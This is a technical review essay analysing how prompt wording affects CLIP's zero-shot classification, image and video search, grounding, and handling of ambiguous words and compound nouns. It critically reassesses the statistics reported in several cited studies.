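*Decoupling Template Bias in CLIP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared bare class names with full prompts on eleven datasets. Templates raised average accuracy from 62.12% to 64.00%, but they also turned 4.93% of all images from right to wrong. The net gain of 1.88 points means that another 6.81% must have gone from wrong to right, so templates changed whether nearly 12% of images were classified correctly.

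The paper's table shows accuracy falling on two of the eleven datasets, although its text describes the improvement as consistent across all of them. Accuracy fell from 46.38% to 42.38% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, and from 45.80% to 44.32% on a set of textures. EuroSAT also had the largest share of images whose classification changed from right to wrong, at 9.79%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute these errors to template bias, meaning that some images resemble the template more than others. They measure this as the cosine between the image and the blank template "a photo of a", which serves as *x·v*. Images that score high for the blank template also tend to score high for full prompts, whatever the class. On EuroSAT, they sorted the images by this similarity, grouped them in sets of 400, and found a correlation of 0.9 between a group's similarity and its accuracy.

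That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Averaging over 400 images removes most of the individual variation, so the correlation for single images could be much lower. Some of EuroSAT's ten classes may also be both easier to recognise and closer to the template. If *x·v* is nearly equal for all classes, it can't determine which class CLIP picks. Clear, typical photographs might be both closer to any caption and easier to classify. The right-to-wrong counts are better evidence that templates cause errors, because the image stays the same and only the prompt changes.

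The proposed correction uses "empty" prompts. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 generate 100 words and phrases for emptiness, kept the 25 most similar on average to the class names, and put them into the template, as in "a photo of nothing". They first trained CLIP only to make each empty prompt equally similar to every image, then combined this with ordinary training on a few labelled images. In the notation above, this makes *x·v* the same for all images.

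They report higher accuracy and smaller differences between templates. Judging by the algebra, though, the method seems better suited to image search, where *x·v* directly harms the results. The method also changes CLIP's weights, so someone who can only choose the prompt's wording can't use it.

### A prompt change that reversed a ranking

Shared wording can have a far larger effect than the simple model allows. *Hyper3-CLIP* (Mahmood, Rueda-Toicen et al., 2026) introduced a model that has an image encoder and a text encoder, like CLIP, but places their outputs in a curved space meant to represent hierarchies such as wholes and parts. The paper tested it against two earlier models of this type, HyCoCLIP and UNCHA.

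Three of the sixteen test datasets, covering food, birds and flowers, came with short prompts such as "flowers : ..." and "bird pics : ...". Mahmood and colleagues replaced these with "a photo of a ..." for all three models and left the other thirteen datasets unchanged.

| Model | Three datasets, short prompts | Three datasets, "a photo of a ..." | All sixteen, before | All sixteen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
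| HyCoCLIP | 33.09% | 35.90% | 44.82% | 45.33% |
| UNCHA | 33.90% | 37.86% | 46.69% | 47.41% |
| Hyper3-CLIP | 3.26% | 42.11% | 40.55% | 47.84% |

With different prompts, Hyper3-CLIP went from near guessing to the best result on the three datasets, and its average over all sixteen went from last to first. The choice of prompts can therefore change which model appears best.

Every flower class had the same prefix, so a template that only added a constant could not have done this, and the prefix must have interfered with the names. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that their training, which used phrases of several words, left the text encoder poorly prepared for such terse prompts, but they didn't test this. The 38.85-point jump is extreme and shouldn't be taken as typical of CLIP. The two other models gained 2.81 and 3.96 points, which is closer to the effects on ImageNet. Even these gains are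 larger than UNCHA's final deficit to Hyper3-CLIP, which is less than half a point over the sixteen datasets.

### Class prompts that attract too many images

Sometimes the leftover terms repeatedly favour the same few classes. In high-dimensional spaces, a few points are often the nearest neighbours of a large share of the others, which is called hubness. In zero-shot classification, a hub is a class whose prompt scores highest for far more images than belong to that class.

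The work on closing the modality gap has the clearest demonstration. Sato and colleagues produced hubs by shifting image and text embeddings too far towards each other, and their derivation is a close relative of the one for templates. If *g* is the difference between the average image and the average text embedding, and α is the strength of the shift, the score before normalisation becomes

$$(x-\alpha g)\cdot(t_k+\alpha g)=x\cdot t_k+\alpha\,x\cdot g-\alpha\,g\cdot t_k-\alpha^2\|g\|^2$$

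For a given image, the second and fourth terms are the same for all classes, so they cancel, as *x·v* did. The third term differs between classes and favours prompts that lie further from the images along the gap.

The quantity $-g\cdot t_k$ predicts which classes will become hubs. At α = 0.5, where the two averages meet, its rank correlation with the number of images assigned to a class was 0.74 on average over ten datasets. At the worst setting on each dataset, a total of 33,804 images that had been classified correctly were misclassified, and the five most common wrong classes accounted for 67% of these errors on average. Subtracting the predicted bias from the scores reduced the concentration on every dataset and recovered part of the lost accuracy on most of them.

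Changing the template doesn't prevent this. Sato and colleagues repeated the experiment with "a photo of a ..." for all ten datasets instead of templates suited to each, and the link between concentration and accuracy was almost as strong (a mean correlation of −0.89, compared with −0.92). But a deliberate shift created these hubs, so the experiment shows how a bias for certain prompts leads to errors, but not how many of CLIP's ordinary errors come from hubs.

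Two ways to reduce hubness need a collection of images as well as the prompts. One subtracts the average image and text embeddings, as in the earlier test of cross-modal transfer. In the simple model, this also removes the shared template vector *v*. The effect of this subtraction on the unshifted model ranged from a loss of 4.2 points on flowers to a gain of 4.1 on EuroSAT. With "a photo of a ..." as the template, EuroSAT gained as much as 15.3 points. The other lowers the score of any prompt that is close to many images. It roughly halved the average loss from the strong shift, from 15.1 points to 7.4.

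### Ensembles, descriptions and random words

Prompt ensembles are the best-supported remedy that requires only text. Based on the algebra, they probably work because averaging prompts shrinks the parts $e_k$ that come from a particular pairing of template and name. It also averages the template vectors, but these mostly cancel anyway. If "origami" pulls a class in one direction and "video game" pulls it in another, much of that pull averages out, while the part that comes from the name stays.

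Volkov and colleagues also tested keeping all the prompts separate instead of averaging them. Eight templates and 1,000 classes give 8,000 prompt embeddings, and they assigned each image to the class of the closest one. This gave an accuracy of 83.87%, compared with 85.09% for averaging the same prompts. Letting the eleven closest prompts vote gave 84.44%. When only the closest prompt counts, an accidental match between an image and one odd pairing of class name and template can decide the class, which would explain the lower accuracy.

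A language model can also write descriptions of each class. Sato and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with five generated descriptions per class of the form "a photo of a ... with ...". Accuracy rose from 62.3% with a single template to 63.5% with the average of the descriptions. Predictions were about as concentrated as with the single template, and under the strong shift the concentration roughly doubled with either kind of prompt, so the descriptions did not protect against hubs.

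Even the small gain may not come from the descriptions' content. WaffleCLIP, a method from 2023, replaced generated descriptions with random words and strings of characters and achieved comparable gains on many classification tasks, so some of the benefit must come from averaging over varied prompts. The CIFAR-100 test compared five descriptions with one template and had no random-word control, so it can't separate the two effects. A test of generated descriptions should include the same number of random ones.

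### When wording stops mattering

In two other experiments, however, the template made hardly any difference, because both used labelled images.

*Vision-Language Model-Based Phase-OTDR Event Classification* (2026) uses CLIP to classify vibrations along an optical fibre as one of six kinds of events, such as digging, walking and watering. The inputs are images of the signal's frequencies over time. The study compared four families of prompts, from short phrases to long descriptions that list what each class is not. With 128 labelled training images per class, accuracy ranged only from 96.74% to 96.82% across the four families. This 0.08-point spread is well below the standard deviation from choosing different training images (0.42 points).

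With the selected prompts and no training, CLIP's accuracy was 16.67%, which is chance level for six classes, because it assigned nearly every image to the same class. The final classifier adds the text scores to scores from the labelled images, and training adjusts the stored embeddings that produce the image-based scores. The text contributed little useful information to begin with, and training could compensate for its bias. The final classifier therefore relied on the labelled images instead of the prompts, so its results do not show that CLIP had become robust to wording.

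The second result, from *DEFTS* (Zeng, 2026), is more informative about the text itself. A zero-shot classifier uses only the part of an image embedding that lies in the subspace spanned by the class prompts, because anything orthogonal to all the prompts has a dot product of zero with each of them. Zeng projected images into this subspace, computed the mean of each class from 80% of the labelled images, and assigned the remaining images to the nearest mean. He did this with bare class names, with "a photo of a ..." and with templates written for each dataset.

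Better templates steadily improved zero-shot accuracy but had little effect on the accuracy of classifying by class means. The subspace held the information needed to separate the classes whichever template produced it, and classifying by class means within it was much more accurate than zero-shot CLIP. Bad wording therefore seems to misplace the class vectors within a subspace that can still separate the classes.

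The simple model predicts something similar. Adding the same *v* to every class vector leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the subspace can barely change. This can't be tested on ImageNet, because its 1,000 prompts span all 768 dimensions of the embedding, so the projection removes nothing.

Labelled images can be used to find better positions for the class vectors, but on ImageNet a simple method needs many of them to beat good prompts. Volkov and colleagues classified SigLIP 2's image embeddings by a vote among the nearest labelled images. Accuracy was 46.57% with one labelled image per class and at best 84.26% with 250, still below the 85.10% of the best prompt ensemble. The vote beat the ensemble only with 500 images per class, at 85.4%.

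## Small edits to search queries

An image search uses a single query, so there are no competing prompts to cancel out the effects of wording. People also write the queries, and they may leave out a full stop, misspell a word or type a few keywords instead of a sentence. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (Tran and Rossetto, 2025) measured how much such edits change video search results.

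Tran and Rossetto took 190 queries from the 2016 to 2022 rounds of TRECVID, an evaluation of video search. Each query describes a place, an object, an action or some combination of these. For each query, they ranked about a million video frames by their similarity to it, edited the query, ranked the frames again and compared the two rankings.

The lexical edits change letter case, punctuation or single characters. The syntactic edits reduce the query to its keywords, or to its nouns and adjectives, and sometimes shuffle the remaining words. The semantic edits replace words with synonyms or paraphrase the whole query.

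Four of the seven models are ordinary CLIP models of various sizes, trained on LAION's public collections of captioned web images. A fifth, FARE2-H14, was made by training the largest of these four further on misspelt text. The other two use language models as text encoders. The model the paper calls LAION5B uses XLM-RoBERTa, and EVA02-L14 uses Llama 3.

### Rank-biased overlap

Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, introduced the measure behind these comparisons. Take the first *d* items of both rankings and compute the share $A_d$ that they have in common. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) is a weighted average of these shares over all depths:

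$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}A_d,\qquad A_d=\frac{|S_{1..d}\cap T_{1..d}|}{d}$$

Here *S* and *T* are the two rankings, and *p* is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how quickly the weights fall with depth. The weights add up to 1, so identical rankings score 1 and rankings with nothing in common score 0.

Suppose a query returns the frames A, B, C, D, E, and the edited query returns A, C, B, D, E, with all later frames in the same order. With *p* = 0.5, the weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. At depth 1 both rankings contain A, so the share of frames in common is 1. At depth 2 they have one frame out of two in common, so the share is 0.5. From depth 3 onwards it is 1 again, and the weights for those depths sum to 0.25. The RBO is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.875. If the edit had swapped A and B instead, the share would be 0 at depth 1 and 1 at every other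 depth, and the RBO would be 0.5.

Tran and Rossetto define instability as 1 − RBO and set *p* to 0.99. At that setting, the two swaps would produce instabilities of only 0.005 and 0.01, because RBO spreads its weight over hundreds of positions. An edit that left the first ten frames unchanged and replaced everything below them would produce an instability of 0.73, while one that replaced only the first ten would produce 0.27. Someone who looks only at the first page of results might therefore notice no difference even when instability is high.

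The paper's results can't have come from the formula it prints. That formula divides the number of shared frames by the number of distinct frames across the two lists, then divides the result by the depth. Two identical rankings would score about 0.05, so instability could never fall below about 0.95, yet the paper reports a baseline of 0.568. *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings* (Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2025), whose first author helped invent the measure, gives the standard definition used above.

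If Tran and Rossetto computed the standard measure, an instability of 0.568 means that the original and edited rankings share 43% of their frames on a weighted average. If they kept the unusual denominator and only the second division is a misprint, the rankings would share about 60%, assuming a similar overlap at every depth.

### Which edits changed the rankings most

The baseline of 0.568 comes from a regression that also estimates the effects of the model and the class of edit. The baseline could be an overall average or the value for one reference group, depending on how the regression codes these categories, so it is best treated as approximate.

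Paraphrases, synonyms and keyword extraction changed the rankings most. Lexical edits changed them less, but even a full stop at the end of a query had some effect, though Tran and Rossetto argue that it should have none.

Extracting keywords can change a query's meaning, so a large change in the ranking isn't necessarily a fault. For example, reducing "a woman in a red coat walking a dog" to its nouns gives "woman coat dog", which leaves out the coat's color and the walking, so the ranking should change. Paraphrases and synonyms are a better test of unwanted sensitivity, provided they keep the query's meaning.

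Shuffling had a smaller effect than extraction, which Tran and Rossetto read as a sign that CLIP often ignores word order. But they shuffled only the extracted lists and never a complete query. "Dog woman coat" asks for much the same thing as "woman coat dog", so this is weak evidence about sentences in which the order matters. (A later section covers direct tests of word order.)

EVA02-L14 and FARE2-H14 were the most stable models overall. EVA02-L14 was the least affected by paraphrases but did poorly on keyword lists. Its text encoder is a large language model, which might explain why it handles rewording well, although its image encoder also differs from those of the other models.

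### Why a full stop counts as the most brittle edit

An edit that moves a query a long way in CLIP's space should change the ranking more than one that barely moves it. Tran and Rossetto therefore divide instability by the size of the move and call the result brittleness:

$$\mathcal{B}=\log\left(\frac{\text{instability}\times\text{inter-query distance}}{\text{distance the edit moved the query}}\right)$$

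Both distances are 1 minus the cosine similarity. The inter-query distance is averaged over all pairs of original queries and adjusts for how widely a model spreads its text embeddings.

Suppose the inter-query distance is 0.5. If a full stop moves a query by 0.005, or 1% of that distance, and causes an instability of 0.2, the ratio of instability to relative movement is 20 and its natural logarithm is 3.0. If a paraphrase moves the query by 0.1, or 20% of that distance, and causes an instability of 0.8, the ratio is 4 and its logarithm is 1.4. The full stop is the more brittle edit even though it changes the ranking much less. The paper reports this pattern for lexical edits in general, especially punctuation and letter case.

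Tran and Rossetto conclude that CLIP overreacts to trivial edits, but part of the pattern follows from the brittleness formula. Cosine distance grows with the square of the straight-line distance, while the frames' scores change in proportion to the straight-line distance. If one edit moves a query a tenth as far as another in the same direction, the scores change a tenth as much, but the cosine distance is a hundredth as large. If instability also falls to a tenth, the ratio inside the logarithm is ten times as large, and brittleness rises by 2.3.

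Even a model whose response was exactly proportional to the size of each edit would therefore look most brittle for the smallest edits. Instability also can't exceed 1, which lowers the ratio for large edits. Dividing by the square root of the cosine distance would remove the first effect. Until someone repeats the analysis that way, CLIP's apparent brittleness to punctuation edits is poor evidence of a special weakness, although the changes in the rankings are real.

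The paper says that most of the models normalise letter case internally, so upper-case and lower-case queries produce identical rankings, but it also names case among the most brittle edits. In models that normalise case, changing it doesn't move the query, so instability is zero and brittleness is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The high brittleness figures must therefore come from models that distinguish upper and lower case, most likely LAION5B and EVA02-L14, with their different text encoders. One version of the paper describes LAION5B as remarkably brittle despite its low instability, which fits this explanation.

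### A changed ranking can be just as good

A small edit can change the results without making them worse. Among a million frames, many will fit a query about equally well and have very close scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.03, the frames ranked 100th and 200th will differ by about 0.005, so neighbours will be about 0.00005 apart. An edit that raised one of these frames' scores by 0.001 would move it past nearly twenty others, which does no harm if they all match the query.

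Research on document search has studied the extreme case, where scores are exactly equal. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, found that 26% of the documents in six years of entries to a web-search evaluation were tied with others. Breaking these ties by document number instead of at random changed the RBO by more than normal rounding in 10% of comparisons. The paper also develops versions of RBO that treat a tie as uncertainty about the order. Exact ties are probably rarer among CLIP's scores, but the same method could treat frames as tied when their scores differ by less than a small threshold. Instability would then reflect fewer reorderings that make no practical difference.

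A more direct test is to count how often the search finds the right image. *Benchmark Granularity and Model Robustness for Image-Text Retrieval* (Hendriksen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with edited captions from MS-COCO and Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photographs. It measures recall, the percentage of captions whose own image appears among the first 1, 5 or 10 results, and adds the three percentages together, so a perfect total is 300. The table gives CLIP's totals.

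| Edit to the caption | MS-COCO | Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|
| none | 91.32 | 108.26 |
| an irrelevant statement added | 84.05 | 105.75 |
| synonyms | 74.12 | 101.26 |
| typos | 66.30 | 87.99 |
| all words shuffled | 41.24 | 69.19 |

Synonyms did less damage than typos for all four models in the study, on all four of its datasets. In the video search, however, synonyms changed the rankings more than typos did. The two studies used different models, images and edits, so their results are only roughly comparable. But one would expect this reversal if synonyms tend to bring up other suitable images, while typos remove part of the query's meaning.

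Shuffling complete captions was very harmful here, unlike shuffling keyword lists in the video search. However, the MS-COCO figure for shuffling is doubtful, because a milder edit, shuffling words only within groups of three, lowered the total further, to 26.11. This didn't happen on the other datasets.

Recall has its own weakness, because only one image counts as correct for each caption. In one example, changing "a couple of mugs" to "a coupel of mugs" improved the result. Several images probably had similar scores, and the misspelling happened to favour the one that counted as correct rather than making the query clearer. A better test would have people judge the relevance of the top results before and after each edit.

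### Choosing one person in a photograph

Close scores cause similar trouble in grounding, where a system has to pick the single region of an image that shows the object a phrase refers to. Deka, Sethi and Ali (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding*, tested this on 263 COCO photographs that contained at least one person. The detector DETR drew a box around each person it found, 7 per image on average, without using any text. CLIP ViT-B/32 then scored the contents of each box against a prompt, and the system picked the highest-scoring box.

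The six prompts were "a person", "a human", "a woman", "a boy with a hat", "people" and "a pedestrian". They led to an average of 2.11 different boxes per image, and to more than one box in over 55% of the images. Even "a person" and "a human" led to different boxes in 17% of the images.

Some of this disagreement is correct. "A woman" and "a boy with a hat" disagreed most often, in 46% of the images, but they describe different people and should select different boxes when both are present. For "a person" and "a human", every box is a correct answer, so in a photograph of seven people a tiny difference in score determines which one CLIP selects. The 17% shows that the choice is unstable, but it isn't an error rate. It may also understate the instability, because the sample includes images with only one box, where disagreement is impossible.

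Deka and colleagues then tested whether prompts with similar text embeddings select the same boxes. Across all 15 pairs of prompts, text similarity and disagreement had a correlation of −0.58, so similarity explained 34% of the variance in disagreement. They conclude that the instability comes mainly from counting only the highest score, not from the text encoder.

Fifteen pairs are too few to establish that. Even if the pairs were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the share of variance explained would run from about 1% to 71%. They aren't independent, because each prompt appears in five pairs. The pair "a person" and "a human" also has a large influence. Without it, the rounded values in the paper's table give a correlation of about −0.45, which would explain only 20% of the variance.

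The paper also reports that averaging the scores of all six prompts made the selection worse, often shifting it to a partial or nondescript region. Averaging templates helps on ImageNet, where every prompt in an average names the same class. An average over "a woman" and "a boy with a hat" instead favours whatever fits both moderately well. Deka and colleagues also support this finding with example images and did not measure accuracy against labelled boxes.

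### Training text encoders to tolerate edits

Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, trained CLIP text encoders to produce nearly the same embedding for a misspelt text as the original encoder produces for the correct one. FARE2-H14 in the video-search test is one of their models. If $f_0$ is the original text encoder and $f$ the one in training, the objective for a text *t* is

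$$\min_f\;\max_{t'}\;\|f_0(t)-f(t')\|^2$$

where *t′* is any version of *t* with at most one character inserted, deleted or replaced. Trying every version would take too long. The method instead puts a space at 50 random positions in turn, keeps the position where this moves the embedding furthest, and tries 50 random characters there. The encoder then trains on the most damaging result.

A character change used in training must not turn a word into a different English word. Otherwise, the encoder would learn to treat "cat" and "car" as the same query. In a test on ViT-L/14, training without this restriction reduced ImageNet accuracy from 74.7% to 65.5%, while training with it reduced accuracy much less.

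The clearest evidence for the text encoder alone comes from classifying news articles by topic. When an attacker could change the single most damaging character in an article, the new text encoders raised accuracy from 44.7% to 60.1% for ViT-L/14 and by about 12 points for two larger models. They lowered accuracy on unedited articles by at most half a point and ImageNet accuracy by 0.2 to 3.0 points.

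For image search, Abad Rocamora and colleagues combined these text encoders with image encoders trained to resist small pixel changes, so the gains below don't come from the text encoders alone. They edited 1,000 MS-COCO captions, choosing the character changes that moved each caption's embedding closest to that of an unrelated text. The table shows how often the search ranked the caption's own image first.

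| Model | Version | Unedited | One character changed | Two characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | standard | 49.11% | 37.31% | 30.66% |
| ViT-L/14 | robust | 48.71% | 45.06% | 40.22% |
| ViT-H/14 | standard | 58.64% | 47.81% | 39.26% |
| ViT-H/14 | robust | 56.80% | 52.97% | 49.31% |
| ViT-g/14 | standard | 60.64% | 47.93% | 37.51% |
| ViT-g/14 | robust | 55.98% | 52.30% | 48.71% |

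This trade is worthwhile only if enough queries contain errors. Based on the one-character results, the robust ViT-L/14 does better overall once about 5% of queries contain such an edit, compared with 26% for the robust ViT-H/14 and 52% for the robust ViT-g/14. Ordinary typos are milder than edits chosen to do the most harm, so the real thresholds are probably higher. When few queries are misspelled, correcting the spelling before CLIP encodes them may be better, since it doesn't change the results for correct queries.

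This training doesn't address rewording. Abad Rocamora and colleagues left out word-level changes because these often alter a sentence's meaning, and a model can't learn to ignore changes in meaning. In the video search, FARE2-H14 accordingly handled lexical edits well but remained sensitive to paraphrases and keyword extraction.

*Fine-tuning CLIP Text Encoders with Two-Step Paraphrasing* (2024) aims to make CLIP respond more consistently to different phrasings by adding paraphrases to the training data. Tran and Rossetto cite this work but did not include its model among the seven they tested, so their results don't show how much such training would stabilize the results of a search through a million frames.

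## Words with several meanings and compound nouns

A search for "crane" can return a lifting machine when the person wanted the bird. This fault lies in the label, since the word names both. If an insect scores high for "cricket bat", the fault lies in how CLIP encodes the phrase, since no reading of it fits the picture. A list of false matches doesn't distinguish these two faults, which the ImageNet audit found about equally often (76 sets for ambiguous words and 78 for compounds).

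One way to tell them apart is to show the prompt and the picture to someone who doesn't know the intended class. If that person accepts the match, the label is ambiguous. Most people would accept the machine for "crane", but nobody who knows the breed would accept a Siamese for "Egyptian cat". People would also reject a cabbage for "cabbage butterfly", a prompt Dreyer and colleagues use to illustrate their method.

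### One vector for every sense

Radford and colleagues gave examples of ambiguous class names in the original CLIP paper. ImageNet has two "crane" classes, one for the bird and one for the machine, and a collection of pet photographs has a class called "boxer", which can also mean an athlete. The text encoder turns each string into a single vector, so if both ImageNet classes use the prompt "a photo of a crane", they get the same score on every image and the classifier cannot tell them apart. The ambiguity of "boxer" is less serious because no other class in the pet collection is an athlete. It causes errors only if the sporting sense shifts the vector so far from the dog that another breed scores higher.

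A simplified model shows what happens to the scores. Let *b* be the vector for pictures of the bird and *m* the vector for pictures of the machine, both of length 1 and at a right angle to each other. A prompt halfway between them gives

$$t=\frac{b+m}{\sqrt2},\qquad t\cdot b=t\cdot m=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\approx 0.71$$

This prompt separates both kinds of crane from a picture of soup, but not from each other. The soup picture would score 0 if its vector were at a right angle to the vectors for both kinds of crane. In the audit's terms, the prompt's valid AUC would be high and its spurious AUC about 0.5.

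If the prompt embedding is instead proportional to 2*b* + *m*, the bird scores 2/√5 ≈ 0.89 and the machine 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. The probe then ranks every bird above every machine, which is good for someone who wants birds but worse than guessing for someone who wants machines.

Context can have the same effect. If adding the word "bird" to the halfway prompt contributes one more *b*, the result is again 2*b* + *m*. The machine still scores 0.45, so a search with a low threshold would still return it. The prompt would need nearly five times as much *b* as *m* to lower that score to 0.2. Classification needs less context if both senses have a prompt. With 2*b* + *m* for the bird and *b* + 2*m* for the machine, each picture scores 0.89 for its own prompt and 0.45 for the other.

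### Does CLIP's text encoder work this way?

Real cosines are much lower than these, and a transformer doesn't have to combine meanings by adding them. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, 2023) argues that the embeddings of composite phrases can be written as sums of vectors called "ideal words". This supports the step of adding "bird" to "crane", but it is weaker support for treating "crane" alone as a sum of its two senses, because the paper is about phrases made of several words.

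Training gives some reason to expect a weighted mixture, because it moves each caption's embedding towards that of its image. The vector for an ambiguous word should therefore end up closest to the kind of picture the word accompanies most often. *OPI at SemEval 2023 Task 1* (2023), which describes an entry to a competition on ambiguous words, reports that CLIP favoured the more common sense of a word. In some cases, CLIP still chose the wrong picture after the prompt had been expanded with phrases pointing to the right one. In the simplified model, the common sense would have such a large share of the vector that a few extra words couldn't outweigh it. The paper doesn't say how often the expanded prompts failed.

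### Choosing among ten pictures

That competition is also the best-known test of CLIP on ambiguous words. *SemEval-2023 Task 1* (Raganato, Calixto and colleagues, 2023) gave each system an ambiguous word, one or two words of context and ten pictures. For "bank erosion", the system had to pick an eroding riverbank over a piggy bank. At least one wrong picture showed another meaning of the word, and others came from the same field as the right one, such as a zebra for "crane" (the bird).

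On the 463 English test items, plain CLIP ranked the correct picture first 60.48% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The best system reached 84.02%. Plain CLIP's errors are not all confusions of meaning. A system that picks a picture of a zebra for "crane", for example, has matched the word to its animal sense but chosen the wrong animal. The published scores don't separate the two kinds of error.

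Annotators chose context words that would be enough to identify the intended meaning. The label is therefore no longer ambiguous, and picking the piggy bank for "bank erosion" is wrong. The test measures how well context steers CLIP away from an unwanted sense. This is a harder problem than a bare "crane", which a person can often fix by writing a clearer label.

Nilukshi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Bridging Lexical Ambiguity and Vision*, reviewed studies from 2016 to 2025 and report that fine-tuning and help from language models improved mean reciprocal rank by up to 6–8%. This measure averages 1 divided by the position of the correct picture. The winning English system of 2023 had already gained almost 16 points over plain CLIP on the same measure, so the review's figure is not an upper limit. The review still lists bias towards common meanings as an open problem.

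### Compounds and their parts

*Do Vision-Language Models Understand Compound Nouns?* (Kumar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark built from 400 common compounds, such as "lab coat". Each compound has three pictures, one of the thing itself and one of each noun in its name. CLIP gets "lab coat" right if the caption "a photo of a lab coat" scores higher with the picture of the lab coat than with either of the other two. The table gives the results for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and for OpenCLIP, a public reimplementation.

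| Prompt | CLIP | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| compound in a template | 78.25% | 83.90% |
| compound with its nouns reversed | 41.00% | – |
| with visual descriptions | 81.15% | – |
| with five example captions | 86.50% | 86.25% |

Guessing would give 33.33%, and people scored 96.25%. Reversed nouns, such as "coat lab" for "lab coat", did not work as well as the originals, so CLIP does not treat a compound as an unordered pair of words.

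Kumar and colleagues also sorted the compounds by what their pictures show. In 106 cases, such as "snow ball", both nouns are visible. In 199, such as "earring", the object looks like one of the nouns (a ring), and the other noun only modifies it. In the remaining 95, such as "cricket bat", the object looks like neither noun. CLIP made the fewest mistakes on this last group.

That result goes against a purely additive model. Suppose *p* and *q* are the vectors for pictures of the two nouns and *w* is the vector for the compound's own picture, all at right angles, and the prompt is proportional to

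$$p+q+k\,w$$

Here *k* measures how much the text encoder has learned about the phrase as a whole. A picture of the compound scores k/√(2 + k²), and a picture of either noun scores 1/√(2 + k²). If the encoder only added the nouns, *k* would be 0, and a cricket bat would score 0 while the insect and the animal each scored 0.71. With *k* = 2, the cricket bat would score 0.82, and the insect and the animal would each score 0.41. A snowball would be easy to match even with *k* = 0, because its picture contains both *p* and *q*.

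So plain addition predicts the most errors for compounds like "cricket bat", but CLIP made the fewest errors on them. CLIP has probably learned many familiar compounds as units, as Kumar and colleagues also suggest. This doesn't help with new or rare compounds, for which *k* may be close to zero.

The paper's main conclusion, that CLIP performs worst on compounds like "earring", is less certain because it is based on the number of mistakes. This group contains half of the benchmark, so it would have the most mistakes even if all three groups were equally difficult. Cosines around 0.25 are normal for a photograph and its caption in CLIP, so the correct answers' scores of about that size don't show that the successes are superficial, as the paper suggests.

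When the model had to choose from all the benchmark's pictures for each compound, accuracy fell to 12%. This test is closer to a real image search, but it also adds errors that have nothing to do with compounds. For example, the benchmark includes both "snow ball" and "snowball", so a picture that counts as wrong may still fit the prompt.

The three-picture version, by contrast, may make compounds look too easy, because Kumar and colleagues removed items whose pictures people found confusing, such as "cheesecake", which is hard to tell from other cakes. "Egyptian cat" is difficult for much the same reason, since other cats match half of the name and look similar.

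### Definitions and parent categories

A definition can clarify which sense of a word is meant, but only if it is the right definition. *Vision Meets Definitions* (2023) added WordNet definitions of ambiguous words to CLIP's input. This corrected 523 wrong answers but made 190 right answers wrong, raising the share of correct first choices from 74.07% to 77.15%. Using a language model trained specifically to identify word senses gave almost the same result, 77.12%.

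Bhattacharya, Perkins and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Word Sense Disambiguation with CLIP through Dual-Channel Text Prompting*, used CLIP to choose the definition whose embedding was closest to the phrase's. They then averaged the phrase and definition embeddings with different weights and tested the results on the 463 English items. Giving the definition a weight of 15% raised the hit rate from 58.10% to 58.96%, a gain of four items. The hit rate fell to 56.59% at a weight of 50% and to 46.22% with the definition alone.

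They suspect that CLIP often picked the wrong definition. The problem is circular because a phrase that leans towards the wrong sense also tends to be closest to the wrong definition. Even the right definition can lose information when it replaces the phrase. For example, a definition of "bank" as the side of a river doesn't mention erosion.

Varied prompts did somewhat better. Bhattacharya and colleagues averaged phrases such as "bank related to erosion" and "a photo of bank erosion", and versions with synonyms, and reached 62.5%. Adding 28 cropped, rotated or recoloured views of each picture lowered the result to 58.5% at the same settings and made the search about eleven times slower. A tuned version with both changes reached 62.2%. With 463 items, each of these figures has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the gain over plain CLIP is uncertain. The organisers' larger CLIP model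 reached 60.48% without these changes.

Adding Spanish translations lowered the hit rate from 57.88% to 55.08%, even though Spanish has different words for a financial bank ("banco") and a riverbank ("orilla"), which should in principle help. French and German did worse. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute the drop to translation errors and the averaging of embeddings. The translator also has to identify a word's sense before translating it, so it can make the same mistake as CLIP.

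Naming the parent category is simpler. Radford and colleagues found that adding "a type of pet" helped with breeds, and similar additions helped with foods and aircraft, but they don't say how much of this came from resolving ambiguous names. In the competition's training set, the context words come from the parent category, as in "chef cook". Plain CLIP got 73.16% right there, compared with 58.10% on the test set, which suggests that naming the parent category may help. But the sets also differ in other ways, because some training words have only one meaning and annotators deliberately made the test's context words difficult.

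How much a parent category helps with a compound depends on what the distractor shows. "A cricket bat, a piece of sports equipment" rules out both the insect and the animal. "An Egyptian cat, a type of cat" rules out a pyramid but may make other cats score even higher. Synonyms have a similar limit, which may be why the full ImageNet labels in the audit helped compounds less than half as much as they helped ambiguous words.

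### Example captions and example pictures

GPT-4 wrote the example captions in the compound benchmark, five short scenes for each compound. One caption for "chocolate crocodile" describes a pastry chef sculpting one. Kumar and colleagues added each caption to the ordinary prompt and averaged the five scores. Accuracy rose by 8.25 points (33 compounds) for CLIP and by 2.35 points for OpenCLIP.

The scenes may help by mentioning things that often appear with the whole object, such as a player with a cricket bat. But as with generated class descriptions, averaging may also explain much of the gain. One caption raised CLIP's accuracy only to 79.55%, while five raised it to 86.50%. On ImageNet, example captions raised accuracy from 71.58% to 76.85%, no better than the 77.01% that Volkov and colleagues got from the same size of CLIP with good class names and ordinary averaged templates.

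Captions resolve an ambiguous label only if they are written for the intended sense. A language model asked for five scenes with a "crane" might describe only building sites, which would make the probe worse for someone looking for birds. The risk is lower for compound nouns because most have one usual meaning.

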